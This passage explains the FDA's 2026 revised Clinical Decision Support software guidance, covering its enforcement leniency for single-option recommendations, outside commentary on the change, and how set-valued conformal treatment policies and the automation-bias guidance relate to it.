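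The FDA relaxed its policy in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

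In another example that closely resembles a set-valued policy, software gives a doctor several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The doctor then reviews and finalises the result.

The new document doesn't settle how to treat a single-option set like {3}. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined how developers should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". Conformal policy learning uses a different standard, under which a drug can fall outside the set because its predicted outcome is slightly too low and still be an acceptable treatment.

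Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA can withdraw its leniency, because it chose not to enforce the requirements and did not reinterpret the criterion. They also criticise the lack of public comment and question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

The 2026 document still warns about automation bias, now under the fourth criterion, but no longer claims that single answers make it more likely. It recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, tell clinicians about missing patient data, and put the most relevant information first to avoid overload. An explanation of a treatment set would have to cover the estimated labels and the randomness level as well as the list itself, so a clinician who reviewed it properly would have more to read.

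Software that offers a list of options still counts as a device if it fails another criterion. The FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, so a system that advises on massive transfusion after an injury would probably count as a device however many options it offered.
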